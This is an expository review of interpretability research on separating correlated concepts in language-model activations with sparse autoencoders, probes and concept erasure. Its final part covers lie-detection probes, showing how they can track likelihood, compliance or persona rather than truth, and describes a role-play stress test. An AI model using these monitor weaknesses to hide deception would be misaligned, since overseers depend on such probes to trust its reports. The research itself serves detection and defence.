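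*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim et al., 2022) turned the idea into a training method. For each pair of features, the method lists all combinations of the values that occur in a batch of images, measures how far each combination is from the nearest real example, and takes the largest distance. Training reduces these distances along with the reconstruction error. The distances tend to be small for pure features, because even an unusual combination, such as a cow on sand, is possible. They are larger for mixed features, which make some combinations impossible. For example, if $T$ and $N$ each range from 0 to 1, then $T+N$ can equal 2 only when $T-N$ is 0. In a study of more than 20,000 models, the method improved disentanglement scores by up to 61% over standard methods.

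Ahuja and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, learned features with independent support match the true variables up to order, shift and scale, even when the variables are correlated. The variables must be continuous and bounded, every pair must have independent support, and a polynomial function must turn them into observations without losing information. In simulations with independent support, the learned features had an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with the true variables. When causal links between the variables ruled out some combinations of values, the average was 0.59 to 0.73.

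The method depends on which combinations exist, so the rarest examples matter most. If two balanced concepts agree 99% of the time, a sample of 144 texts has a 74% chance of missing at least one of the two combinations in which they disagree. Noise causes the opposite error, because a single odd activation can make an impossible combination look possible.

### Labels for the nuisance

If the researcher knows the nuisance and can label it, the most direct remedy is to sample the four combinations of concept and nuisance equally. This can discard most of the data. If the two labels agree on 90% of 2,000 texts, only 400 remain after balancing. Any overlap between the true directions also remains.

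Linear erasure keeps all the texts and removes the nuisance from the activations instead. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can detect a concept if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$P = W^{+} U U^{\top} W$$

$W$ first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $UU^\top$ then deletes the direction in which the averages differ, and $W^+$ reverses the rescaling.

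In correlated data, this also deletes part of the target. In the toy network, where $T$ and $N$ are again $+1$ or $-1$, erasing science at a correlation of 0.8 leaves only $T - 0.8N$, which has these values:

| Sentence | Share of sentences | $T$ | $T - 0.8N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, about science | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Positive, not about science | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Not positive, not about science | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |
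| Not positive, about science | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |

The average is zero for both the science sentences and the others, as the method guarantees. But 90% of the sentences now lie at 0.2 or −0.2 instead of 1 or −1, so a little noise can hide their sentiment. A nonlinear classifier could also still identify the science sentences perfectly, because each of the four values belongs to only one kind of sentence. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of linear methods and calls full erasure largely an open problem.

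SPLICE, Holstege and colleagues' successor to LEACE, also preserves the covariance between activations and target, so it needs target labels too. In the toy network, it does this by multiplying $T - 0.8N$ by $1/(1-0.64)$, or about 2.8, which enlarges the noise by the same factor. The factor grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The theorem behind SPLICE excludes the case in which target and nuisance have the same covariance direction after rescaling, because no projection can then delete one and keep the other. Klein's way of estimating the nuisance direction avoids this loss in the toy network.

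### Matched pairs and several collections

A matched pair consists of two inputs that differ in one concept. Subtracting one activation from the other removes everything they share, so the correlation between concepts no longer matters. Träuble and colleagues trained VAEs on pairs of images that differed in a single random factor, without labeling which one. The pairs preserved the correlation, so a correlated factor usually changed only slightly within a pair. Even so, the pairs helped the models separate the factors much better, often perfectly, at every strength of correlation.

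Such pairs occur naturally in video, where little changes from one frame to the next. For text, someone usually has to write them, as the crowdworkers did for the restaurant reviews, and any other change they make becomes part of the difference between the two texts.

Several collections of data can replace pairs if the researcher knows how the collections differ. Ahuja and colleagues consider collections in which one variable is fixed, such as images that all have the same background colour. They require one feature to be constant on that collection and prove, again for polynomial functions, that this feature must then match the fixed variable up to shift and scale. In simulations with one such collection per variable, the average correlation with the true variables rose from 0.60–0.80 to 0.95–1.00. On rendered images of two balls, it was only 0.33–0.43 with one collection per variable and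 0.81–0.88 with nine.

Comparing collections can also help if only the correlation differs between them. In the toy network, the difference of means is proportional to $(1, 0.8)$ in a collection with a correlation of 0.8 and to $(1, 0.2)$ in one with a correlation of 0.2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $(0, 0.6)$, which gives the nuisance direction without any nuisance labels. This works only if nothing else correlated with sentiment changes between the collections, and real sources rarely differ in just one respect.

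### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues relax the requirement that a pair differ in one concept. Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from pairs that differ in several unknown concepts. Its input is the difference between two activations,

$$\Delta h = h' - h$$

If activations are linear in the concepts, then $\Delta h = A\,\Delta c$, where $\Delta c$ lists how much each concept changed and the columns of $A$ are the true directions. Concepts that stay the same drop out. The encoder $r$ and decoder $q$ are both linear apart from a constant. There is no ReLU, so a feature can be negative when a concept decreases. Training solves

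$$\min_{r,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta h - q(r(\Delta h))\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\Delta h)\|_0 \le \beta$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the features that are not zero. An ordinary SAE trades reconstruction against sparsity, whereas here the limit $\beta$ on the average number of active features is fixed. Counting is hard to optimise, so in practice the constraint applies to the sum of the features' absolute values.

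The theorem guarantees the stronger grade of identifiability, with one decoder direction per concept, under four premises:

1. Activations are linear in the concepts.
2. The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more such concepts than the activation has entries.
3. The changes in the data span all the varying concepts.
4. The changes are diverse enough. For any two varying concepts, some pairs must change the first and leave the second alone. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

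The theorem also assumes that the number of features equals the number of varying concepts and that $\beta$ equals the true average number of changes. In their language model experiments, Joshi and colleagues instead used as many features as the activation has entries.

In the proof, perfect reconstruction first gives the weaker grade, so the features can only be a linear mixture of the true changes. The constraint then rules out mixtures because mixing always raises the average number of active features. If only sentiment changes within a pair, a pure featurizer uses one feature, while one that mixes the concepts into $T+N$ and $T-N$ uses two. If both concepts change, the changes could cancel in $T-N$, but they almost never do so exactly when their sizes vary continuously.

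The fourth premise allows correlation, and even nested concepts, such as physics and science, can meet its first part. Two science texts can differ in whether they are about physics. A biology text and a sports report differ in whether they are about science, though neither is about physics.

### Whether random pairs are enough

Joshi and colleagues say that researchers can draw two texts at random from an existing dataset. Their experiments did not test this because they used prepared pairs. Random pairs meet the first part of the fourth premise if all combinations of concepts occur, but they make two other requirements harder to satisfy.

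The second premise is plausible when the two items in each pair are similar, because most concepts then cancel. But two random web pages can differ in almost any concept, so across many pairs nearly every concept in the network varies, and there may be far more such concepts than the few thousand entries of an activation.

The continuity premise fails if concepts are simply on or off. The paper's appendix gives a distribution with finitely many values as an example. This failure matters most when concepts correlate. Suppose sentiment and science agree in 90% of texts, the researcher draws pairs at random, and we compare pure features with a mixed featurizer that has one direction for sentiment ($u$) and one for sentiment and science together ($u+v$).

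| What differs within the pair | Share of pairs | Active pure features | Active mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiment only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Science only | 9% | 1 | 2 |
| Both, in the same direction | 40.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 0.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Both featurizers reconstruct every difference perfectly, but the mixed one is sparser and also satisfies the constraint, so the guarantee no longer holds. With balanced concepts, the mixed featurizer is sparser whenever the two concepts agree in more than two thirds of texts, a correlation of just 0.33. Measuring sparsity by the sum of the features' absolute values, instead of by counting active features, does not prevent the problem at 90% agreement. If the true directions are perpendicular and have length 1, that sum averages 0.90 for the mixed features and 1.00 for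 the pure ones.

Real concepts usually vary by degree inside a network. Some sentences are more cheerful than others, for example, and this variation may bring the data closer to the premise. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, SSAE scores held steady until the correlation reached 1. Joshi and colleagues' correlated dataset is less informative here because each pair was meant to change only the language, from English to either French or German.

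Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found another source of training pairs in tokens from the same sequence. They had noticed that SAE features could track a grammatical property closely and still have no effect when changed. For example, one feature was active only on adjectives, but steering with it did not alter how many adjectives the model produced. They therefore proposed treating the correlations between tokens as natural interventions, since tokens in the same sequence share many underlying factors, much like neighbouring frames of a video. Features learned this way often did affect the output. The models were tiny transformers trained on artificial grammars, and Menon and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The idea also seems better suited to parts of speech than to sentiment and science, which usually stay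 the same throughout a sentence and so would rarely differ within a pair.

### Naming the nuisance or assuming how data vary

Labels work only for a nuisance variable that the researcher has thought of. Pairs, collections and independent support can handle one she hasn't thought of, but only if the data vary in the way the method requires, which she can only partly check. For example, if her activations form three clusters instead of four, she knows that one combination of concepts is missing. But she cannot tell from the activations whether that combination is impossible, as with nested concepts, or just absent from her sources.

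## An experiment with adjustable correlations between four concepts

In practice, how far a featurizer can separate correlated concepts also depends on the network, the method and the amount of data. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science from 0 to 1 in the sentences they used to train featurizers, and kept the network and the test sentences the same. They published the work in December 2025 and revised it for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

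### Sentences from a grammar

A grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with a label for voice, tense, domain and sentiment. All four concepts are uncorrelated in the test sentences. These examples show the range:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Domain | Tense | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pleasant surprise is endorsed advantageously by the talented artist." | Positive | Other | Present | Passive |
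| "The event was explained in the recent report." | Neutral | News | Past | Passive |
| "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land." | Negative | Fantasy | Past | Active |
| "As of today, the discredited theory rejects the inconclusive evidence." | Negative | Science | Present | Active |

The grammar's phrases often express several concepts at once. Subjects depend on both domain and sentiment, so "the evil sorcerer" is used for negative fantasy and "the innovative company" for positive news. Verbs express sentiment, tense and voice. The resulting sentences are stilted, but every label is correct, which is hard to achieve with natural text.

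Mueller and colleagues used two frozen language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They first checked that the middle layer of each model represents the concepts clearly. A linear probe for each value, such as past tense or fantasy, was almost always right about its own value and no better than chance at predicting the other concepts. The layer therefore contains each concept, even if another featurizer fails to recover it.

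### Correlation and frequency

Each value of a concept is about equally common in the uncorrelated sentences, so about a quarter are about science and a third are positive. With these frequencies, science and positive sentiment cannot correlate perfectly. Even if every science sentence were positive, some positive sentences would have to be about something else, and the correlation would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac14 \times \tfrac23}{\tfrac13 \times \tfrac34}} = 0.82$$

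To go higher, the two frequencies have to move closer together. Mueller and colleagues chose whichever set of sentences came closest to the correlation they wanted. Suppose they kept every sentence in which the two labels agree and discarded the same share of both kinds of conflicting sentence, those with only one of the two concepts. The training data would then change like this:

| Correlation | About science | Positive | Conflicting |
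|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 22% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 15% | 3% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.9, positive sentences would be less than half as common as before. Adding copies of positive science sentences instead of discarding any would make both concepts more common, but could not raise the correlation above 0.71. Either way, frequency changes along with correlation, which matters for SAEs in particular because an SAE gains less from representing a rarer concept.

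Tying two values together also creates other correlations. When all positive sentences are about science, none are news, so positive sentiment and news correlate at −0.26 in the last row of the table.

Another experiment largely avoids the frequency problem by correlating past tense with passive voice. Since each occurs in about half of the sentences, they can correlate perfectly without becoming rarer. The results were mostly similar, so the change in frequency is probably not the main reason scores fell at high correlations.

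### Probes and four kinds of SAE

Each probe was a logistic regression trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples of its target concept. Balancing the examples does not remove the correlation between the target and the nuisance concept.

Two of the SAE types, ReLU and Top-K, are standard. The Top-K SAEs kept 128 features active per input, many more than the four labelled concepts would need. The ReLU SAEs were barely sparse, with about 50% to 59% of their features at zero for a typical input, so they are a poor test of what a strong sparsity penalty could achieve.

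A third type, SpADE, comes from Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, who argue that every SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged in activation space. In a ReLU SAE, each feature has a flat boundary, with activations that switch it on to one side and the rest on the other. Top-K features compete, which suits concepts that differ in angle, but fixing their number implies that every concept needs equally many. SpADE aims to handle concepts with curved boundaries or different numbers of dimensions. It computes

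$$f = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \|h - W_i\|^2$$

where $W_i$ is a point in activation space that belongs to feature $i$. Features whose points lie close to the activation become active, and Sparsemax sets most of the others to zero.

The fourth type is the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from differences between two activations. Mueller and colleagues trained SSAEs on the final layer, where the theory behind them is most plausible. They trained the other SAEs on the middle layer because those types had done worse on the final layer in pilot experiments. This gives each method favourable conditions, but a difference between an SSAE and a Top-K SAE could come partly from the layer. For comparison, the researchers also tested SAEs trained on large collections of natural text.

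### Recovering the concepts

All scores here are mean correlation coefficients (MCC) on the uncorrelated test sentences. Probes scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9 between concepts. Probe and SpADE scores held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then fell. SSAEs scored lower than probes, but their scores stayed flat until the correlation became perfect. When past tense was tied to passive voice, probes again scored highest, by a wide margin, but their scores dropped sharply from a correlation of 0.9 onward. Top-K SAEs and SSAEs were among the best unsupervised methods in both experiments.

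The large training set helps explain how a featurizer could still separate concepts at high correlations. At 0.9, the selection scheme in the table would leave about 6,000 conflicting sentences. At a correlation of 1, it would leave none, and the training set would also lack phrases such as "the successful team", which the grammar produces only for positive news. Part of the drop at that point may therefore come from unfamiliar wording in the test set.

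Mueller and colleagues paired each sentence with another drawn at random, so the SSAE result is also evidence about random training pairs. In theory, such pairs can favour mixed features even when the correlation is well below perfect, yet the SSAE scores did not fall. The features may still have mixed slightly without affecting the score.

MCC is not very sensitive to small mixtures of concepts. A noiseless sentiment feature that responds to science 20% as strongly as to sentiment still correlates with sentiment at 0.98 on sentences where the two are uncorrelated, and averaging over four concepts hides most of that small loss. A training correlation of 0.5 is therefore not a safe limit, even though the probes' scores held steady up to that point. At a correlation of about 0.4, Klein found that the outputs of many accurate service probes changed noticeably when only the opinion of the food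 changed. Klein's restaurant reviews were also a harder case, because the network's directions for the two opinions overlap strongly. The grammar's concepts are easy to detect, so a probe gains little accuracy by also using a correlated concept.

Reconstruction quality is an even weaker sign of the problem. On the uncorrelated test sentences, Gemma's Top-K SAE explained 78.1% of the variance after uncorrelated training, 78.2% after training at a correlation of 0.5, 76.4% at 0.9 and 73.1% at perfect correlation. SpADE's explained variance fell more on Gemma, from 90.6% to 84.4% at a correlation of 0.9, but hardly changed on Pythia. A researcher who measured reconstruction on sentences like the training ones would probably see an even smaller drop, because those sentences contain few of the combinations that cause trouble.

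### Whether to search for correlates

In the first version of the paper, Mueller and colleagues urge researchers to look for concepts that correlate with their target. In the later version, they say that a good architecture may make this unnecessary unless the correlation is nearly complete.

The flat SSAE scores support the later advice, but the probe still recovered the concepts better than the SSAE at correlations up to 0.9, even after its own scores had started to fall. A researcher with labels would therefore do better to keep the probe and reduce the correlation in its training data. The first version's advice is still right in that case, especially when the correlation is above 0.5.

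The later advice is more useful to someone who must choose an SAE without labels. But she would need to know that no important correlation in her data is close to 1, which she can only find out by looking for correlates. Her data may also contain far fewer conflicting examples than the grammar produced. If she started with 2,000 texts instead of hundreds of thousands, the same selection scheme at a correlation of 0.9 would leave only about 30 conflicting examples.

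### Ten features for one concept

A single feature may score low because it mixes concepts or because it captures only part of one. To test the second explanation, Mueller and colleagues trained sparse probes, which can use only a limited number of features. They chose these by fitting a logistic regression that pushes most weights to zero, then keeping the features with the largest weights.

Probe scores levelled off at around ten features for Top-K SAEs, SpADE, SSAEs and the SAEs trained on natural text, by which point the probes had recovered most of the performance of a probe on the full activation. Probes on ReLU features kept improving between 10 and 50 features, which is consistent with those SAEs not being very sparse. Probes on single entries of Gemma's activation vector needed more dimensions than probes on the better SAEs' features. Single entries did much better in Pythia, perhaps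 because its activation vector is smaller, so ten entries make up a larger fraction of it.

Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. This may be because the grammar expresses positive sentiment through separate phrases, such as "brilliant scientist", "celebrates" and "with remarkable success". An SAE could devote a feature to each group of phrases, and a detector for positive sentiment would then need several of them. Mueller and colleagues instead suggest that some concepts may inherently need more than one dimension. The sparse probe results are consistent with either explanation. In both cases, a researcher who steers with one feature uses only part of what the SAE has learned about the concept.

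### Selectivity, concept independence and disjointness

Judging by the detection results, steering a sentiment feature should change sentiment and little else. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set a feature to five times its largest value in the training data, decoded the result and added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They then used probes on the network's final layer, trained on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, to estimate how the probability of each concept value had changed.

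Let $E_{ij}$ be the size of the change in the log probability of value $j$ when they steer with the feature chosen for value $i$. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own value with its effects on the others. Concept independence compares the same effect with what the other features do to that value:

$$\text{Selectivity}_i = \frac{E_{ii}}{\sum_j E_{ij}}, \qquad \text{Independence}_i = \frac{E_{ii}}{\sum_j E_{ji}}$$

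Both sums leave out $i$ itself and the other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more positive necessarily makes it less neutral or negative. The scores have no upper limit, and a score of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the unintended effects combined.

The following matrix is invented. Each row shows what happens when a researcher steers one feature, and every change is an increase.

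| Steered feature | Science | Positive | Past tense | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4/2 = 2 |
| Positive | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Past tense | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| **Concept independence** | 4/4 = 1 | 6/2 = 3 | 2/2 = 1 | |

The science feature is the most selective of the three, but science is not very independent, because the positive-sentiment feature also changes it by 3. Positive sentiment is the most independent value, although its feature also changes other values considerably.

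Disjointness concerns what happens when two features change at once. Two features are disjoint if their joint effect on a concept equals the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta_i(f_i, f_j) = \Delta_i(f_i) + \Delta_i(f_j)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log odds of value $i$. If the matrix entries are changes in log odds, steering the first two features together should raise the log odds of science by 4 + 3 = 7. A result of 5 would mean that the features interact. Two features can be perfectly disjoint without being selective, because the definition of disjointness allows each to change every concept.

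### Side effects at low and high correlations

The table shows average scores from the first version of the paper. The score before each slash is for a training correlation of 0.1, and the score after it is for 0.9. Mueller and colleagues did not include SpADE in this comparison.

| SAE | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
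| ReLU | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.29 / 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.33 |
| SSAE | 0.33 / 0.62 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.22 / 0.21 |

The four concepts have 11 values in total. If steering a feature moved all of them equally, the average selectivity would be about 0.13, so steering did affect the target values more than unrelated ones. But a score of 0.30 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect, or roughly 40% of it for each unrelated value. The most selective feature in each setting scored between 0.61 and 2.74. The feature that scored 2.74 contributes 0.25 to the SSAE's average of 0.62 on Pythia, so that average is a poor guide to the typical SSAE feature.

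Confounded training data do not explain most of the entanglement in this experiment. If they did, the scores should be high at a correlation of 0.1 and lower at 0.9, but they are already low at 0.1. Of the 12 averages, seven rise with the correlation, two stay the same and three fall, by at most 0.05. The side effects on tense and voice are especially clear evidence, since neither science nor positive sentiment was correlated with tense or voice in the training sentences.

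The averages cannot show whether confounding strengthened the link between science and positive sentiment. Suppose every selectivity score starts at 0.30, with equal side effects on all unrelated values. If training at a correlation of 0.9 doubled the science feature's effect on positive sentiment and the positive sentiment feature's effect on science, the selectivity of these two features would fall to about 0.26 and 0.27, but the average over 11 values would fall by less than 0.01. Mueller and colleagues also plotted the effect of each feature on each value and found no significant change in the overall pattern at correlations up to 0.9. A large extra effect on this one pair is therefore unlikely, but there could still be a modest one.

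When concepts are perfectly correlated, and so inseparable in theory, sample texts suggest some mixing. Given the opening "It has been found that", Pythia normally produced repetitive text about the first person. With a positive-sentiment feature from a ReLU SAE trained on perfectly correlated concepts, it wrote about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system, which sounds more technical than positive. With the corresponding feature from an SAE trained on uncorrelated concepts, it repeated a phrase about the most important part of a process. Mueller and colleagues report that SAEs trained with perfect correlation tended to change several concepts at once, but they present these texts as a sanity check and did not score them.

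### Why the effects add up

The researchers expected features to interact more as the training correlation rose, but they found almost no interaction at a correlation of either 0.1 or 0.9. $R^2$ measures how well the sum of two separate effects predicts the joint effect, where 1 is a perfect prediction. It was between 0.98 and 1.00 in 22 of 24 cases. The other two values, 0.93 and 0.94, were for the effect on science when steering with ReLU SAEs in Gemma.

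In the first version, Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that features occupy separate subspaces, that is, act along different directions in the activations. But effects also add up whenever the rest of the network responds roughly linearly to the change, even if two features have the same direction. Adding that direction twice doubles its effect. An appendix to the later version defines disjointness more cautiously, as the absence of interaction.

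For SSAEs, the result may follow from the set-up alone. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the final layer, where the probes also measure the effect. If they steered there too, the steering change passes only through a linear decoder and a linear probe, so the effects must add up exactly. All eight SSAE values are 1.00. For the other SAEs, the change passes through half of the network, so their high values are more informative.

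A linear mixture of concepts would produce the same combination of additive effects and poor selectivity. Suppose a featurizer's directions are mixtures of the true ones, described by a matrix $L$. Joshi and colleagues show that increasing feature $k$ by 1 then changes every concept $j$ by $L_{jk}$. With two concepts and

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

raising the first feature by 1 changes the first concept by 1 and the second by 0.3. Raising both features changes the concepts by 1.4 and 1.3, exactly the sums of the separate effects. The mixture could be undone with $L^{-1}$, but Joshi and colleagues note that learning this matrix requires pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. The pairs in this experiment were random.

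Additivity also makes it less likely that steering at five times a feature's maximum, which is a large change, simply disrupts the network. Severe disruption would probably make the combined effect of two changes differ from the sum of their separate effects. If the response is close to linear, weaker steering would reduce the intended and unintended effects in log odds by about the same factor, so it would not make a feature much more selective.

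### Other sources of side effects

The network itself may represent related concepts along overlapping directions, as Klein found for opinions of food and service. Steering along the true direction of one concept would then also change the output of a probe for the other, no matter how the researcher chose the training sentences.

Another possible source is that some phrases in the grammar express two concepts at once. "Celebrated" is both positive and past, and "the evil sorcerer" is both negative and fantasy. Steering a feature for such a phrase would affect both concepts, even though they are uncorrelated across sentences. Mueller and colleagues found that most features were sensitive to only one concept, which counts against a large role for such features. However, their measure of importance could miss a weak second response that steering at five times the maximum would amplify.

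The choice of feature also affects the results. In the first version, they estimated how much switching off each feature would lower a final-layer probe's output, by multiplying the feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. They then steered the feature with the largest average estimate. This method selects for a strong effect on the target but does not penalise side effects. They chose the feature that correlated best with the concept's labels for the later version's main results. The general pattern was the same, although features chosen by gradient had much larger effects and were slightly less selective.

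Other work also finds that detection scores are a poor guide to steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines the ten features with the largest coefficients for each task. It estimates these coefficients from the features' activity, without steering them. In four sets of results, the typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the effect of small steering changes. The coefficient and the effect had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of task-feature pairs, so a feature with one of the highest detection scores can still push the output in the wrong direction.

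The probes that measured the effects could themselves create apparent side effects. Mueller and colleagues argue against this, noting that each final-layer probe had high accuracy on its own concept and only chance accuracy on the others. But the proxy $T + 0.6N$ would pass the same check. With a threshold of 0.8, its yes-or-no predictions always match $T$, so on uncorrelated balanced data they match $N$ only half the time. Its score still changes by 0.6 when $N$ changes. A more direct check would be to edit one concept in a sentence and measure how much the scores for the others change, as Klein did.

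Measuring only the target concept would hide even more. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a test in which a concept became increasingly dependent on the rest of the data. According to a classifier, the steering succeeded every time, at every level of dependence. But on a stricter measure, which also checked whether the rest of the sample stayed the same, the error rose from 0.011 to 0.206, still far below the error from leaving the sample unchanged. Mueller and colleagues measured all four concepts, so they could at least detect changes in the other three.

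The selectivity and independence scores depend on how likely the target was before steering. If a probe gives a sentence a 50% chance of being positive, steering can raise the log probability by at most 0.69, whereas lowering the probability of an unrelated value from 50% to 1% changes its log probability by 3.9. A feature that works as intended can therefore get a low score when its target was already fairly likely. The scores are better for comparing SAEs on the same sentences than for judging whether a feature is selective in an absolute sense.

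### Narrow text and few concepts

All four concepts are categorical, with at most four values each, and Mueller and colleagues say that continuous concepts could give different results. They designed the experiment to find out when and why featurizers fail, and leave the question of how often this happens in practice to larger benchmarks. The experiment tests only two correlated pairs, one at a time, so it can't represent a natural corpus, where a concept may correlate weakly with hundreds of others.

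The narrow training text also affected the SAEs in ways unrelated to correlation. SAEs trained on large natural corpora recovered past tense far better than those trained on the grammar's sentences, especially in Gemma, even though no one had removed the correlations from those corpora. For that concept, more varied text apparently helped an SAE more than uncorrelated labels did.

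## Truth and its correlates in lie-detection probes

Mueller and colleagues could control the correlations in their sentences because they wrote the grammar and knew every concept in it. A researcher who wants to detect lies can label statements as true or false, but true statements also tend to share other properties, and she can't control for all of them because nobody has a complete list.

A lie-detection probe is a linear probe that uses a language model's activations to score whether its answer is truthful. Researchers usually say a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. They take its beliefs to be what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

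In ordinary conversations, a true answer usually has at least three other properties:

- It is likely. Developers train chat models to be honest, so the true answer is usually the one the model would give.
- It is compliant. People who ask a question usually want the right answer, so a false one fails to do what they asked.
- It fits the persona, meaning the character the model is playing. By default this is a helpful assistant, whose views mostly match the facts.

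A lie-detection probe could score well by detecting any of the correlates of truth instead of truth itself. Adding more conversations of the same kind would not separate these correlates from truth, because the correlations come partly from how developers train the model.

### Early warnings

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between whether a short statement is true and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and 0.95 for statements about Spanish translations. Adding "not" to the statements made the correlations negative, at −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

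Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likelihood alone, using text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely word or the 100th most likely. These probes classified the Spanish translations accurately but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially where truth and likelihood conflict. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the network represents something about truth beyond plausibility. They could not distinguish truth from common belief, because all their statements were uncontroversial.

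In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier set of truth probes. The probes judged scientific statements with 81–83% accuracy, but negated versions of such statements with only 37–41%. After they added negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements was only 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann listed other properties that a probe trained on such data could detect instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "believed by person X". They argued that better data can eliminate some but not all of these. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and those are mostly statements that people believe and can check.

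### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

Role-play separates truth from some of its usual correlates, because a model playing a flat-earther will fluently deny that the Earth is round. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used role-play to test existing probes, with system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the conversation) for 15 personas. Five are real-world personas, such as a conspiracy theorist and an astrologer, five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician.

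Each persona answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. The Ptolemaic astronomer, for example, had to say whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered all 1,486 questions twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and revised most of the questions. The system prompts could describe a persona but not tell it what to answer. Llama 3.3 70B then judged whether the persona's answer clearly contradicted the facts, and the first author checked the results by hand. A question stayed in the dataset only if all three models passed, so the data exclude hedged or half-hearted role-play.

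Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by the default assistant's beliefs, even when the model is playing another character. They confirmed those beliefs by sampling five answers to each question from the assistant.

### How earlier probes learned about honesty

The eight probes tested all come from earlier work, are linear, and are named after their developers. They differ mainly in their training data. Two of them are based on representation engineering (RepE).

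| Probe | Training data | What else separates honest from dishonest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements about cities and Spanish words, with and without "not" | Likelihood, though the negated statements work against this |
| Zou RepE | True scientific facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | The instruction, and whether the statement obeys it |
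| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Nearly the same as Zou RepE | The same |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Stories in which a character has a reason to be honest or to deceive | The character's situation |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | Answers about cities after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, then the question "Did you lie?" | The instruction |
| Cundy DolusChat | 129,776 answers that repeat or contradict information in the system prompt | Agreement with the prompt |
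| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "Yes" and "no" in reply to "Are you a helpful AI?" | The word itself |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" and "no" in reply to "Are you being deceptive?" | The word itself |

The two RepE probes are trained only on true statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or to be untruthful. A true statement complies with the honest instruction and violates the untruthful one, so the labels for "honest" and "compliant" are identical.

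*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) introduces the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activations where the model answers the follow-up question. The hope is that a lie is easier to detect when the model has just had to evaluate whether it lied.

The results cover nine earlier probes because von Klinski and colleagues also adapted Marks/Bürger Truth to conversations. Their version, Marks/Bürger Lie, uses the same statements but inserts each one as the model's reply to a request for a fact.

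### The same persona for both answers

In the persona data, every false answer follows a persona's system prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising eccentric characters.

Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built a second version in which both answers follow the persona's prompt, as if the model had just written them. For example, after the conspiracy theorist's prompt, one answer is that the evidence confirms the 1969 Moon landing, and the other is that the government filmed it in Hollywood. The prompt no longer helps identify the true answer, and all three usual correlations reverse. The true answer is now the less likely one, goes against the instruction to play the role, and contradicts the persona's beliefs.

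The true answer is also text that the model would not have written as the persona, which could itself cause a probe to make errors. As a check, the researchers put both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, where the false answer was the one the model would not have written. Seven of the nine earlier probes did better there than under the persona's prompt, some by a wide margin, so this mismatch alone does not explain their errors.

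### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

To find out which correlates the probes were using, von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller datasets, each setting truth against one of them.

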